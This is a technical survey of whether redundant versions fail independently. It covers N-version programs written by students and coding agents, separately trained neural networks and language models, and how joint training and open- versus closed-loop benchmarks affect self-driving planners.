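Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages or agents did not prevent this. Both programs failed at least once in 158 pairs from different agents, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 81 of the 146 such pairs in different languages.

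The most common mistake was in the conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

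Two conditions in the specification caused a second problem because they don't define whether to measure the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can reverse the answer in close cases because the supplied comparison function has limited precision.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle conditions better than the circle conditions, which are hard but do not seem ambiguous. Clearer wording might remove the disagreement about angles, but a programmer can understand what "fits inside a circle" means and still choose the wrong formula. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they described to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic rather than to the specification.

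### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Single versions averaged 387.44 failures per million, and voting triples averaged 130.99. They count a vote as failed when at least two of its three versions fail on an input, even if the wrong outputs differ. The formula for independent failures gives the probability of the same event, so its result can be compared with the average for triples.

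If every version failed independently at the average rate of p ≈ 0.000387, a triple would fail about 3p², or 0.45 times per million. The exact figure for these programs is lower because their failure rates differ. The 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, and each triple contains three pairs, so the expected rate is about 0.31 failures per million. Voting reduced failures threefold, but the triples still failed more than 400 times as often as independent versions would have.

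The same calculation for the 1986 programs, using the number of versions that failed on each input, gives a failure rate of about 37 in a million for the average triple. This agrees with the rounded figure of 0.00004 in Knight and Leveson's reply.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
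| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, single version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.31 |

Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students', although the agents' programs looked more independent by their number of coincident failures, which was 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students'. That count treats an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which 18 fail, and the agents' failures were highly concentrated.

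In each of the three languages, 419 inputs caused more than one version to fail, and no triple failed more than 419 times. The published averages fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. Under that pattern, 5,406 of the possible triples contain at least two of those programs. If each of these triples failed 419 times and the others never failed, the average would be 130.96, almost exactly the reported figure. So a triple usually either never failed or failed about as often as a typical faulty program. About 68% of the triples never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

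Much of the threefold gain also came from outvoting one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The other 47 versions average about 173 failures per million, and if the pattern above is right, voting would reduce this only to between 120 and 140. Voting protects well against a single bad version but not against a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

These numbers come from one specification and one program per combination, so another run could give quite different counts. They don't show that people generally write more diverse programs than AI agents do.

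### How much of the expected gain survives

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of problems. They had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming contest tasks in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. Each solution had to pass three basic tests before it could join a vote. The main tests were ten ordinary cases per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size.

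Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the share of the expected benefit that voting actually delivers:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

A value of 1 means that voting worked as well as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that voting did not improve reliability. Reliability here is the proportion of cases in which a program, or a vote, passes every test for its problem.

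| Versions in the vote | Average reliability | Share of expected gain, all combinations | Same model only | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Adding two more versions barely changed the share. Mixing models helped most, but the result depended on which models were combined. The best pairing reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44. Varying the prompt made little difference, even with instructions to write an unconventional solution.

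Contest problems have precise specifications with a single correct behaviour, so ambiguous wording can't explain most of these shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that even programs that failed on different tests often failed for the same reason. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them wrongly used overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

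The study is a limited guide to safety-critical software. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems of middling difficulty to get enough failures to analyse, and they did not test the largest models. Their prediction for independent versions also assumes that a version is equally likely to fail any test of a problem. Some of the gain lost relative to that prediction therefore reflects hard tests that most programs fail, although such tests reduce the benefit of voting as much as any other shared weakness does.

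Measuring voting's benefit as a share of the expected gain can also make it look better than it is when failures are rare. For the 1986 programs, voting eliminated 665 failures per million, about 95% of the reduction that independence would have given. But the remaining failures are what matter in a safety-critical system, and there were 37 per million, 34 times as many as independence predicts.

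### Three versions or one good one?

Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that several versions can be worth building even if they don't fail independently. Ron and colleagues report his view that redundancy can still deliver a useful improvement in practice, and they see their own results as confirming it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini agree in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable than a single version "on average".

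The 1986 data support Hatton, since few engineers would turn down a 19-fold improvement. But the money for triplication could be spent on other things, such as more testing, and the agents' programs show that the choice can be close. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing a 200-case acceptance test. About 7,000 random cases would expose it 95% of the time, and running them is inexpensive if the correct answers are available. Any of the 27 programs that never failed would then be a better choice than the average triple.

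Voting doesn't need the correct answers, which are often unavailable. Testers may also overlook the same special cases as programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, no voting combination was more reliable than programs written by GPT-OSS alone, an open model from OpenAI. Those programs had a reliability of 0.98 without voting, and 0.97 when combined by vote with programs by GPT-4.1-mini, the best partner model.

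## Do separately trained neural networks fail independently?

Separately trained neural networks usually do not fail independently. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes three different networks trained on the same photographs of German road signs and tested on 6,315 others. The networks misread 1.8%, 2.7% and 5.7% of them. If they had failed independently, two or more would have misread the same photograph in about 19 cases. A majority vote was wrong on 133 photographs, which can happen only when at least two networks misread the same one.

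Researchers call this design N-version machine learning. It uses separately trained models in place of separately written programs. Programmers don't write the networks' behavior, so they can't build the same misunderstanding of geometry into it, but the networks can still make the same errors if they have training data, labels or pretrained parts in common.

### Why the mistakes overlap

A network learns from examples, so a gap in the examples can become a gap in every network trained on them. Errors in the labels can have the same effect. If the people who label street scenes regularly overlook pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, every network trained on those labels learns to overlook them too, whatever its design.

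Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same records of Californian house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, and some correlations exceeded 0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a second test, on small photographs of everyday objects, two convolutional networks (which scan an image for local patterns) made similar errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of other kinds of model. So models trained on the same data don't always make strongly correlated errors. However, these networks had only 2,000 training images each, and Li and colleagues didn't try to make them accurate. The few errors that well-trained networks make may overlap more or less than these did.

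Giving each model slightly different inputs may not make their errors much more independent either. Li and colleagues built eight house-price models and withheld a different variable from each. When the missing variables had little predictive value, the models' errors stayed strongly correlated. Withholding an input makes models err differently only if they would otherwise have relied on it.

Many developers also start from the same pretrained network, known as a backbone or foundation model, and adapt it to their own task. If the backbone doesn't distinguish a sheet of plywood from a wall, the networks built on it may not either. Li and colleagues adapted eight image backbones to four tasks. Networks built on the VGG backbones had lower average error rates than those built on ResNet backbones in every task. This shows that a backbone's quality carries over to the networks built on it, but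 not that two networks with the same backbone fail on the same image.

Some inputs are hard for any network. For example, a distant pedestrian in dark clothes at night may occupy only a few dim pixels. Such images correspond to the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

An attacker can also create difficult inputs by making small changes to an image that cause a network to misread it. Networks trained on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns, so a change designed to fool one network may fool another that the attacker has never seen. Failure rates measured on ordinary images are weak evidence of this risk, because the attacker searches for inputs on which the networks fail together.

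### Coverage and certainty

Two measures describe how much a set of versions could gain from voting. Coverage is the share of cases that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If S is the set of all cases and Eᵢ the set on which version i errs, then

coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |S|

certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |S|.

A vote that picks one of the versions' answers can't be more accurate than the coverage, which is the share of cases that at least one version gets right. If the vote also never overrules a unanimous answer, it can't be less accurate than the certainty, which is the share that every version gets right. Adding a version can't lower the coverage or raise the certainty.

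Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, apply coverage and certainty to individual objects. In their example, two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. An OR rule finds the person and the bicycle, which is the upper limit because no voting rule can find an object that both detectors missed. An AND rule finds only the person. Counted over whole images, both measures would be zero because neither detector found all three objects.

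False detections complicate this. Suppose one detector also reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Nagao and Machida count this as a fourth case, in which the other detector is right because it reports nothing. Coverage is now 3/4 and certainty 1/4. The OR rule finds the bicycle but accepts the false pedestrian, while the AND rule rejects the pedestrian but misses the bicycle, so each rule is right in two of the four cases. To be right in three, the voter would need a way to distinguish the correct lone report from the false one.

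In this example, coverage also rose from 2/3 to 3/4 even though the detectors found no additional objects. High coverage can therefore come partly from a detector that raises many false alarms.

The upper limit doesn't apply if the rule can produce an answer that no version gave. Soft voting can do this because it adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each answer. Suppose three networks each give 40% to the correct sign and 60% to a wrong one, with a different wrong sign for each network. All three are wrong, but the correct sign has the highest total, at 120% against 60% for each wrong sign.

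### Object detectors in a driving simulator

Nagao and Machida tested their measures in CARLA, a driving simulator that records the exact position of every object. They collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in one simulated town. In one set of tests, the same detector, YOLOv8n, processed images from up to five cameras mounted at most 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. In the other set, up to five different detectors processed the images from the centre camera.

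YOLOv8n with the centre camera alone was right in 80.6% of cases. Five cameras raised coverage to 90.3% but lowered certainty to 68.7%. Five detectors raised coverage to 95.6% but lowered certainty to 62.8%.

Voting performed much worse than these coverage figures would allow. Nagao and Machida scored the combined outputs by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The centre camera alone scored 0.522. With five cameras, the score fell to 0.387 when the system accepted every reported object, 0.374 when it required a majority, and 0.308 when it required unanimity. Part of the loss arose because the test used the objects visible from the centre as the reference for every camera, and these objects can appear displaced or partly hidden from the side.

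The different detectors did better. Four of them scored highest, at 0.609, with a rule that accepted any object reported by at least two. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Adding SSD, the weakest detector, as a fifth reduced the group's score to 0.559.

Nagao and Machida then added two more detectors from the YOLO family and tried all 35 possible groups of three. Under 2-out-of-3 voting, no group matched RetinaNet alone, and the best scored 0.571. Accepting every object that any of the three reported gave at most 0.593. The group with the highest coverage, 94.7%, scored only 0.557 under 2-out-of-3 voting. Coverage was still a useful guide to the 2-out-of-3 score, with a correlation of 0.61 across the 35 groups.

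Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the other two, since this suggests that it behaves differently from both. But certainty is also low when a detector is wrong more often, so designers should check the candidate's error rate too.

### Which differences between versions help most?

Coverage and certainty also show how often two versions fail together. Both are wrong in a share 1 − coverage of all cases, and at least one is wrong in a share 1 − certainty. These two shares add up to the sum of the two versions' error rates. Taking an error by either version at random, the chance that the other version is wrong too is therefore

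2(1 − coverage) / [(1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty)].

Applying this to Nagao and Machida's published figures gives the following results.

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 23.3% | 80% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 52% |
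| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% |

If the errors were independent, the last column would show 20% or less. The overlap for missed objects is probably higher than the table shows, because false detections, which often appear in only one version, lower the measured overlap.

In this experiment, changing the architecture reduced shared errors far more than moving the camera 30 centimetres or using a newer model from the same family. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors, but accepting every object that either reported scored worse (0.551) than using FCOS alone (0.570).

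Neither this experiment nor the traffic-sign study isolates the effect of the training data or of the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing only the seed probably adds the least diversity, because the data, labels and architecture stay the same. New data collected and labelled by different people should remove more of the shared causes of failure. Confirming this ranking would require an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

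### Cameras, radar and lidar

Using different types of sensor removes causes of failure that changing a network cannot. A camera needs light, and a low sun can dazzle it. Lidar supplies its own light, but fog and spray scatter it. Radar works well in fog but gives a much coarser picture. One type of sensor may therefore clearly detect a pedestrian that another misses.

Sensors that use different physics can still have correlated failures, because the same bad conditions can affect several of them. Suppose that 1% of driving is in fog, and that a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in fog. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about 26 times in a million. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only about 2 in a million.

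Software can also cause detectors to fail together. If engineers train both detectors on labels made from camera images, anyone the labellers couldn't see will be unlabelled in both training sets. A network that combines the sensor data can also make mistakes that none of the sensors caused.

To measure joint failures, engineers would have to record the same scenes with cameras, radar and lidar, establish separately what was there, and count the misses by weather and lighting. Nagao and Machida used only cameras, and Gao and colleagues used only photographs, so neither study shows how much independence radar or lidar adds. Mobileye tries to exploit this kind of diversity by giving its car one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar.

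### Language models from different companies

The largest comparisons of separately trained networks use language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

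These figures measure how often two models agree when both fail, not how often both fail. This agreement matters because a voter can't detect the failure when their outputs match.

Models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 74% agreement there for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. On the second, high accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company or architecture did.

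Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They corrected for how often accurate models agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, the models have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, because (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to each option.

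The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main explanation. Replacing the usual transformer architecture with Mamba also did not seem to be enough to make models differ. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the pattern, because good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

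Stronger models can share a larger fraction of their failures than weaker ones and still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models each fail on 20% of questions and share half of their failures, while two strong models each fail on 5% and share 80%. The weak pair fails together on 10% of questions and the strong pair on 4%. The strong pair is safer, but adding the second model removes only a fifth of the failures, compared with half for the weak pair.

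Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Comparing models two at a time can be misleading because the same pairwise figures can give different failure rates for a majority vote. For example, three models might each fail on 100 of 1,000 inputs, with every pair sharing ten failures, exactly as independence would predict. If every pair shares the same ten, all three models fail on those ten inputs, and so does a majority vote. If each pair shares a different ten, the three models never all fail on the same input, but the vote fails on 30 inputs.

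Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 models were wrong, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only about 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, some of which may have faulty answer keys, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

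Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because when many models are tested, at least one is likely to guess right. Chen asked models graduate-level science questions without answer options, and on 12.7% of the questions, every model was wrong. Open questions are the closer comparison for a self-driving car, because it doesn't choose from a list of four answers either.

Adding more models can't remove a shared weakness. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for equally accurate models on yes-or-no questions. It assumes that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. As the number of models grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

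Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where e is the error rate of a single model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the vote errs at least 3.5% of the time, however many models take part.

Majority voting can also do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often had a clear majority.

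Choosing models from different families may not make their errors more independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 after corrections for extreme values, and errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than between them. Asking the same model a question repeatedly averaged out its random variation but left the error it tended to make on that question.

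Forecasting provides weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But some correlation is unavoidable because the outcomes are partly chance. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always have identical errors.

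### Average accuracy and dangerous errors

Voting can greatly improve average accuracy without preventing the errors that kill people. For example, three pedestrian detectors might each miss one hazard in 1,000 and raise a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000. Their false alarms might be independent while their missed hazards are all the same. If 100 in a million situations contain a hazard, 2-out-of-3 voting would then reduce total errors from about 1,000 per million situations to about three, without reducing the number of missed hazards.

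Designers therefore need to measure the overlap separately for misses and false alarms. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It lets the dependence between models differ for good and bad cases, then sets the number of votes needed for approval from how common bad cases are and how serious each type of error is.

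Gao and colleagues rated every possible confusion between two road signs as harmless, minor or severe. Mistaking one warning sign for another may be harmless, while reading a limit of 60 km/h as 120 is severe. Each network's risk score counts a severe error as ten minor ones, and networks with lower scores get more weight in the vote.

They combined three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, in several ways. Simple majority voting made 17 severe errors, the same number as EfficientNetB0 alone, and was slightly less accurate. Weighted soft voting, which adds up the networks' weighted probabilities, reduced severe errors to 11. On a different random half of the test photographs, it reduced them only from 16 to 14, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

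Gao and colleagues then altered the photographs to make the networks fail. The results below are for the stronger of their two methods, at its milder setting.

| System | Accuracy, original photographs | Severe errors | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% | 33 | 46.9% | 539 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.2% | 16 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
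| Weighted vote on labels | 98.2% | 16 | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the voting systems with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which makes the benefit of voting look large. Majority voting was more accurate under attack than EfficientNetB0, a fairer baseline, but made nearly three times as many severe errors.

Even the comparison with EfficientNetB0 may overstate the benefit of voting. In the first test, EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the total weight, so a weighted vote on labels would always choose its label. EfficientNetB0 and the weighted vote have identical results on the original photographs in the table, which suggests that its weight was again above half. They should then have matched under attack too, but the weighted vote was 5 points more accurate. EfficientNetB0 and the voting systems were therefore probably tested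 on different altered photographs. If the weighted vote shows how EfficientNetB0 would have done on the voting systems' photographs, soft voting reduced severe errors from 62 to 48 and raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

Some of the majority vote's severe errors may come from its rule for disagreements. When all three networks gave different answers, Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet was the least reliable network. A car could instead treat the disagreement as a warning and slow down, but this wouldn't help when two networks agree on the wrong sign.

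## Does training the whole system together beat training its parts separately?

Redundant channels that vote should fail on different inputs, which is a reason to train them separately. But the stages of a single pipeline have to work with one another's outputs, so there is a case for training those together. End-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car, have improved greatly since 2023. However, the main benchmark comparisons change both the architecture and the training data, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from joint training.

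### The case for joint training

Interfaces between stages lose information. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) concede this in *Autonomous decisions*, although their company, Mobileye, sells driving systems built around such an interface. Their interface, the "sensing state", describes the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car. The lost information causes errors that statisticians call bias, which more training data doesn't remove. A network that goes straight from video to driving commands avoids this bias, although the limited computing power in a car restricts it in other ways.

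A module's own score may also be a poor guide to how well the car drives. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are in the car's path. Detector A misses 100 objects, one of them in the path. Detector B misses only 50, but 20 of those are in the path. B has the better detection score but is far more dangerous. Engineers can give nearby objects more weight, but they then have to guess how much each kind of mistake matters, whereas joint training derives the weights from the driving error.

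Separate training can also leave a planner unprepared for errors from the perception stage. A planner trained on correctly labelled positions may treat every position it receives as accurate. If the two stages train together, the planner can learn to leave more room at night, when distance estimates are unreliable. Engineers can get some of this benefit by training the planner on recorded perception outputs, but they have to repeat the work whenever they change the perception stage.

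Finally, a set of hand-written rules becomes harder to extend as it grows. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might conflict in some situation. To handle a new situation, a learned planner needs examples of it instead of another rule.

### How a driving error reaches the first stage

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that a perception stage with weight a turns an image into an intermediate value z, and a planner turns z into an action y. The effect of a on the final error L is then a product with one factor for each step:

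∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂z × ∂z/∂a.

For example, an obstacle is 20 metres away, but the perception stage estimates 30. The planner sets the speed in metres per second to half the estimated distance in metres, so it chooses 15. The human driver in the training data chose 10. If L is the squared difference between these two speeds, then at 15 it rises at a rate of 10 per extra metre per second. The planner's speed rises by 0.5 for each extra metre of estimated distance, so L rises at a rate of 5 per metre. Training therefore lowers the distance estimate, even though nobody supplied the true distance.

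Joint training can use errors in the final action to correct an earlier module only if a small change in that module's output changes the action. A bare label such as "static object" blocks the correction, because slightly changing the module's weights usually produces the same label. Jointly trained pipelines therefore pass probabilities or other continuous numbers between modules.

Training adjusts the planner too, and it could remove the error by changing the planner's factor from a half to a third. The car would then drive at the right speed while the perception stage still reported 30 metres. An engineer reading the log would be misled, and so would any checker that relied on the distance. To keep intermediate outputs readable, developers add a separate term for them:

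L = L_driving + λ L_perception,

where λ sets the importance of a correct distance relative to a correct speed.

UniAD (2023) is the standard early example of such a design. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with establishing the practice of optimising perception, prediction and planning jointly. Researchers usually call UniAD end-to-end, but it is a jointly trained pipeline rather than a monolithic system, and Kapse places it close to the hybrid designs because its training also includes losses for the intermediate perception results.

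### Why open-loop scores mislead

In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but the path doesn't affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the path and generates sensor data from its new position. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes open-loop testing as efficient and simple but unable to capture interaction with other road users.

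Early open-loop tests measured how far the proposed path was from the one the human driver took. A planner can do well on this measure without sensing the road, because cars mostly keep moving as they were. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes planners that achieved competitive scores on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, without camera images, using little more than the car's own motion and a navigation command. One of them, AD-MLP, had a success rate of zero on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator.

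In 2023, work on another benchmark, nuPlan, exposed a similar weakness. The planner PDM-Open scored highly in open-loop tests by following the centre line of a lane while largely ignoring other road users. A related planner, PDM-Closed, uses rules to generate and score candidate paths, and it beat the learned planners of the time in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. Developers later built the NAVSIM benchmark around this way of scoring paths, as *MomADv2* (2026) explains.

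In the first version of NAVSIM, the planner sees one moment of a real drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The other road users then repeat their recorded movements. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score as

NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids causing a collision, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The other terms measure progress (EP), the time left before a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A path that makes only 60% of the expected progress but is otherwise perfect still scores 83%, so the formula penalises excessive caution only mildly.

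Löwens and colleagues tested how much of this score depends on seeing the current traffic. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored image features from earlier drives at the same place. The modified planner had information about the road layout, how busy the place usually was, and the car's speed and acceleration, but not about whether anyone was in the road at the time. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers.

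The car's initial motion explains part of this result. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the planner could continue braking without seeing the red light. It also drove cautiously where traffic was usually heavy. With neither cameras nor memories, DrivoR scored only 72.9.

The difference was much larger in closed-loop tests, where the planner's decisions affect its later inputs. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in the RealEngine simulator, the memory version scored 87.1 in open loop and the camera version 86.6. In closed loop, the memory version fell to 72.3, while the camera version scored 88.2. In safety tests with artificially added road users, the memory version scored 28.1 and the camera version 53.8.

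Long closed-loop drives aren't enough by themselves. On the HUGSIM simulator's nuScenes scenarios, where drives lasted up to 56 seconds, the memory version scored 32.2 and the camera version scored 36.4. Löwens and colleagues suggest these 87 scenarios are too easy because they come from only 12 mostly straight routes.

The second version of NAVSIM also checks traffic lights and driving direction. Its harder test, navhard, adds simulated views from positions the car might reach next. According to *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), navhard multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score on these simulated views. The memory version of DrivoR still scored 45.0, close to the camera version's 46.7.

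PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, remained competitive on the navhard benchmark in 2026. It scored at least 50, while ZTRS, the best camera-based planner in Löwens and colleagues' comparison, scored 48.1. But PDM-Closed received the true positions of surrounding objects and ZTRS had to find them in images, so the scores don't show that a rule-based planner is better than a learned one with the same information.

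### Closed-loop results in 2026

The table below combines results from Löwens and colleagues with results from Gao and colleagues, who used AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real scenes. Success on Bench2Drive means completing a route without an infraction. In AlpaSim, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Otherwise it scores up to 1 for progress.

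| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | Bench2Drive success | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | 83.4 | 16.4% | 0.119 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.7% | 0.185 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 30.5% | 0.349 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 60.0% | – |
| SimLingo | – | 66.8% | – |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | – | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | – | 0.907 |
| DrivoR with memories, no cameras | 91.1 | 9.5% | – |

DrivoR has the highest NAVSIM score in the table but succeeds on half as many Bench2Drive routes as DriveSuprim. Löwens and colleagues had to reimplement DrivoR for Bench2Drive, which may have affected its result. UniAD, whose design many later systems followed, scores lowest of the camera-based planners on all three tests.

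Planners given the simulator's true state do much better on Bench2Drive than planners that rely on cameras. LEAD, the best of the true-state planners in Löwens and colleagues' comparison, succeeds on 92.3% of routes. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore lie in working out what is on the road, although LEAD also differs from the camera-based planners in other ways.

The AlpaSim scores partly measure familiarity with the simulator. Only py123d_garage and Lao Siji had trained on its reconstructed scenes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the others may have done badly because the images looked unfamiliar. On the full HUGSIM benchmark, where neither py123d_garage nor Lao Siji had trained, they scored 0.457 and 0.460. WA-JEPA, a planner with no closed-loop training, scored 0.461.

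Lao Siji came third in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge without training all of its stages together for the task. Gao and colleagues started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, froze the part that processes images, and trained only 5% of the parameters, mostly in the part that plans the path. In preliminary experiments, training the image-processing part too raised the NAVSIM score by only 0.17 points at most. This is closer to a controlled test of joint training than the comparisons between different planners. But the image-processing part had already learned from large amounts of real driving, and the experiments used an open-loop score.

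Closed-loop practice helped far more. After training only on recorded human driving, the policy scored 0.766 in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues then let it drive in the simulator, recorded where it went off course and taught it to return to the lane, which raised the score to 0.908. More training on human recordings didn't produce this gain. In one experiment, longer training brought the planned paths closest to the human ones but also caused the most additional collisions and departures from the road.

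Much of Lao Siji's safety came from a hand-written rule outside its network. The rule limits the car's speed based on the network's estimate of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. Lao Siji was then no better than py123d_garage, which can't use the rule because it doesn't estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

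This shows a practical use for readable intermediate outputs. It doesn't show that networks can't learn to brake, because Gao and colleagues never trained Lao Siji to slow down, and without the rule it drove at speeds it hadn't been trained on.

Closed-loop tests can also penalize good driving. In AlpaSim, the other cars replay their recorded movements and don't react to the tested car. If the tested car stops correctly but starts again later than the human driver did, a recorded car may hit it from behind. Programming the traffic to react avoids this problem, but the traffic may then behave unrealistically.

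### Copying common mistakes

A network that imitates human drivers learns the most likely action, which isn't always the correct one. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe this as learning "common & incorrect" behaviour instead of "rare & correct" behaviour. Their example is stop signs, where most drivers slow down without stopping completely.

If nine out of ten drivers in the training data roll through a stop sign, a planner that always picks the most likely path would roll through every time. One that chooses paths in proportion to their frequency would do so 90% of the time. More data of the same kind would only give the network a more precise estimate of how often drivers do this.

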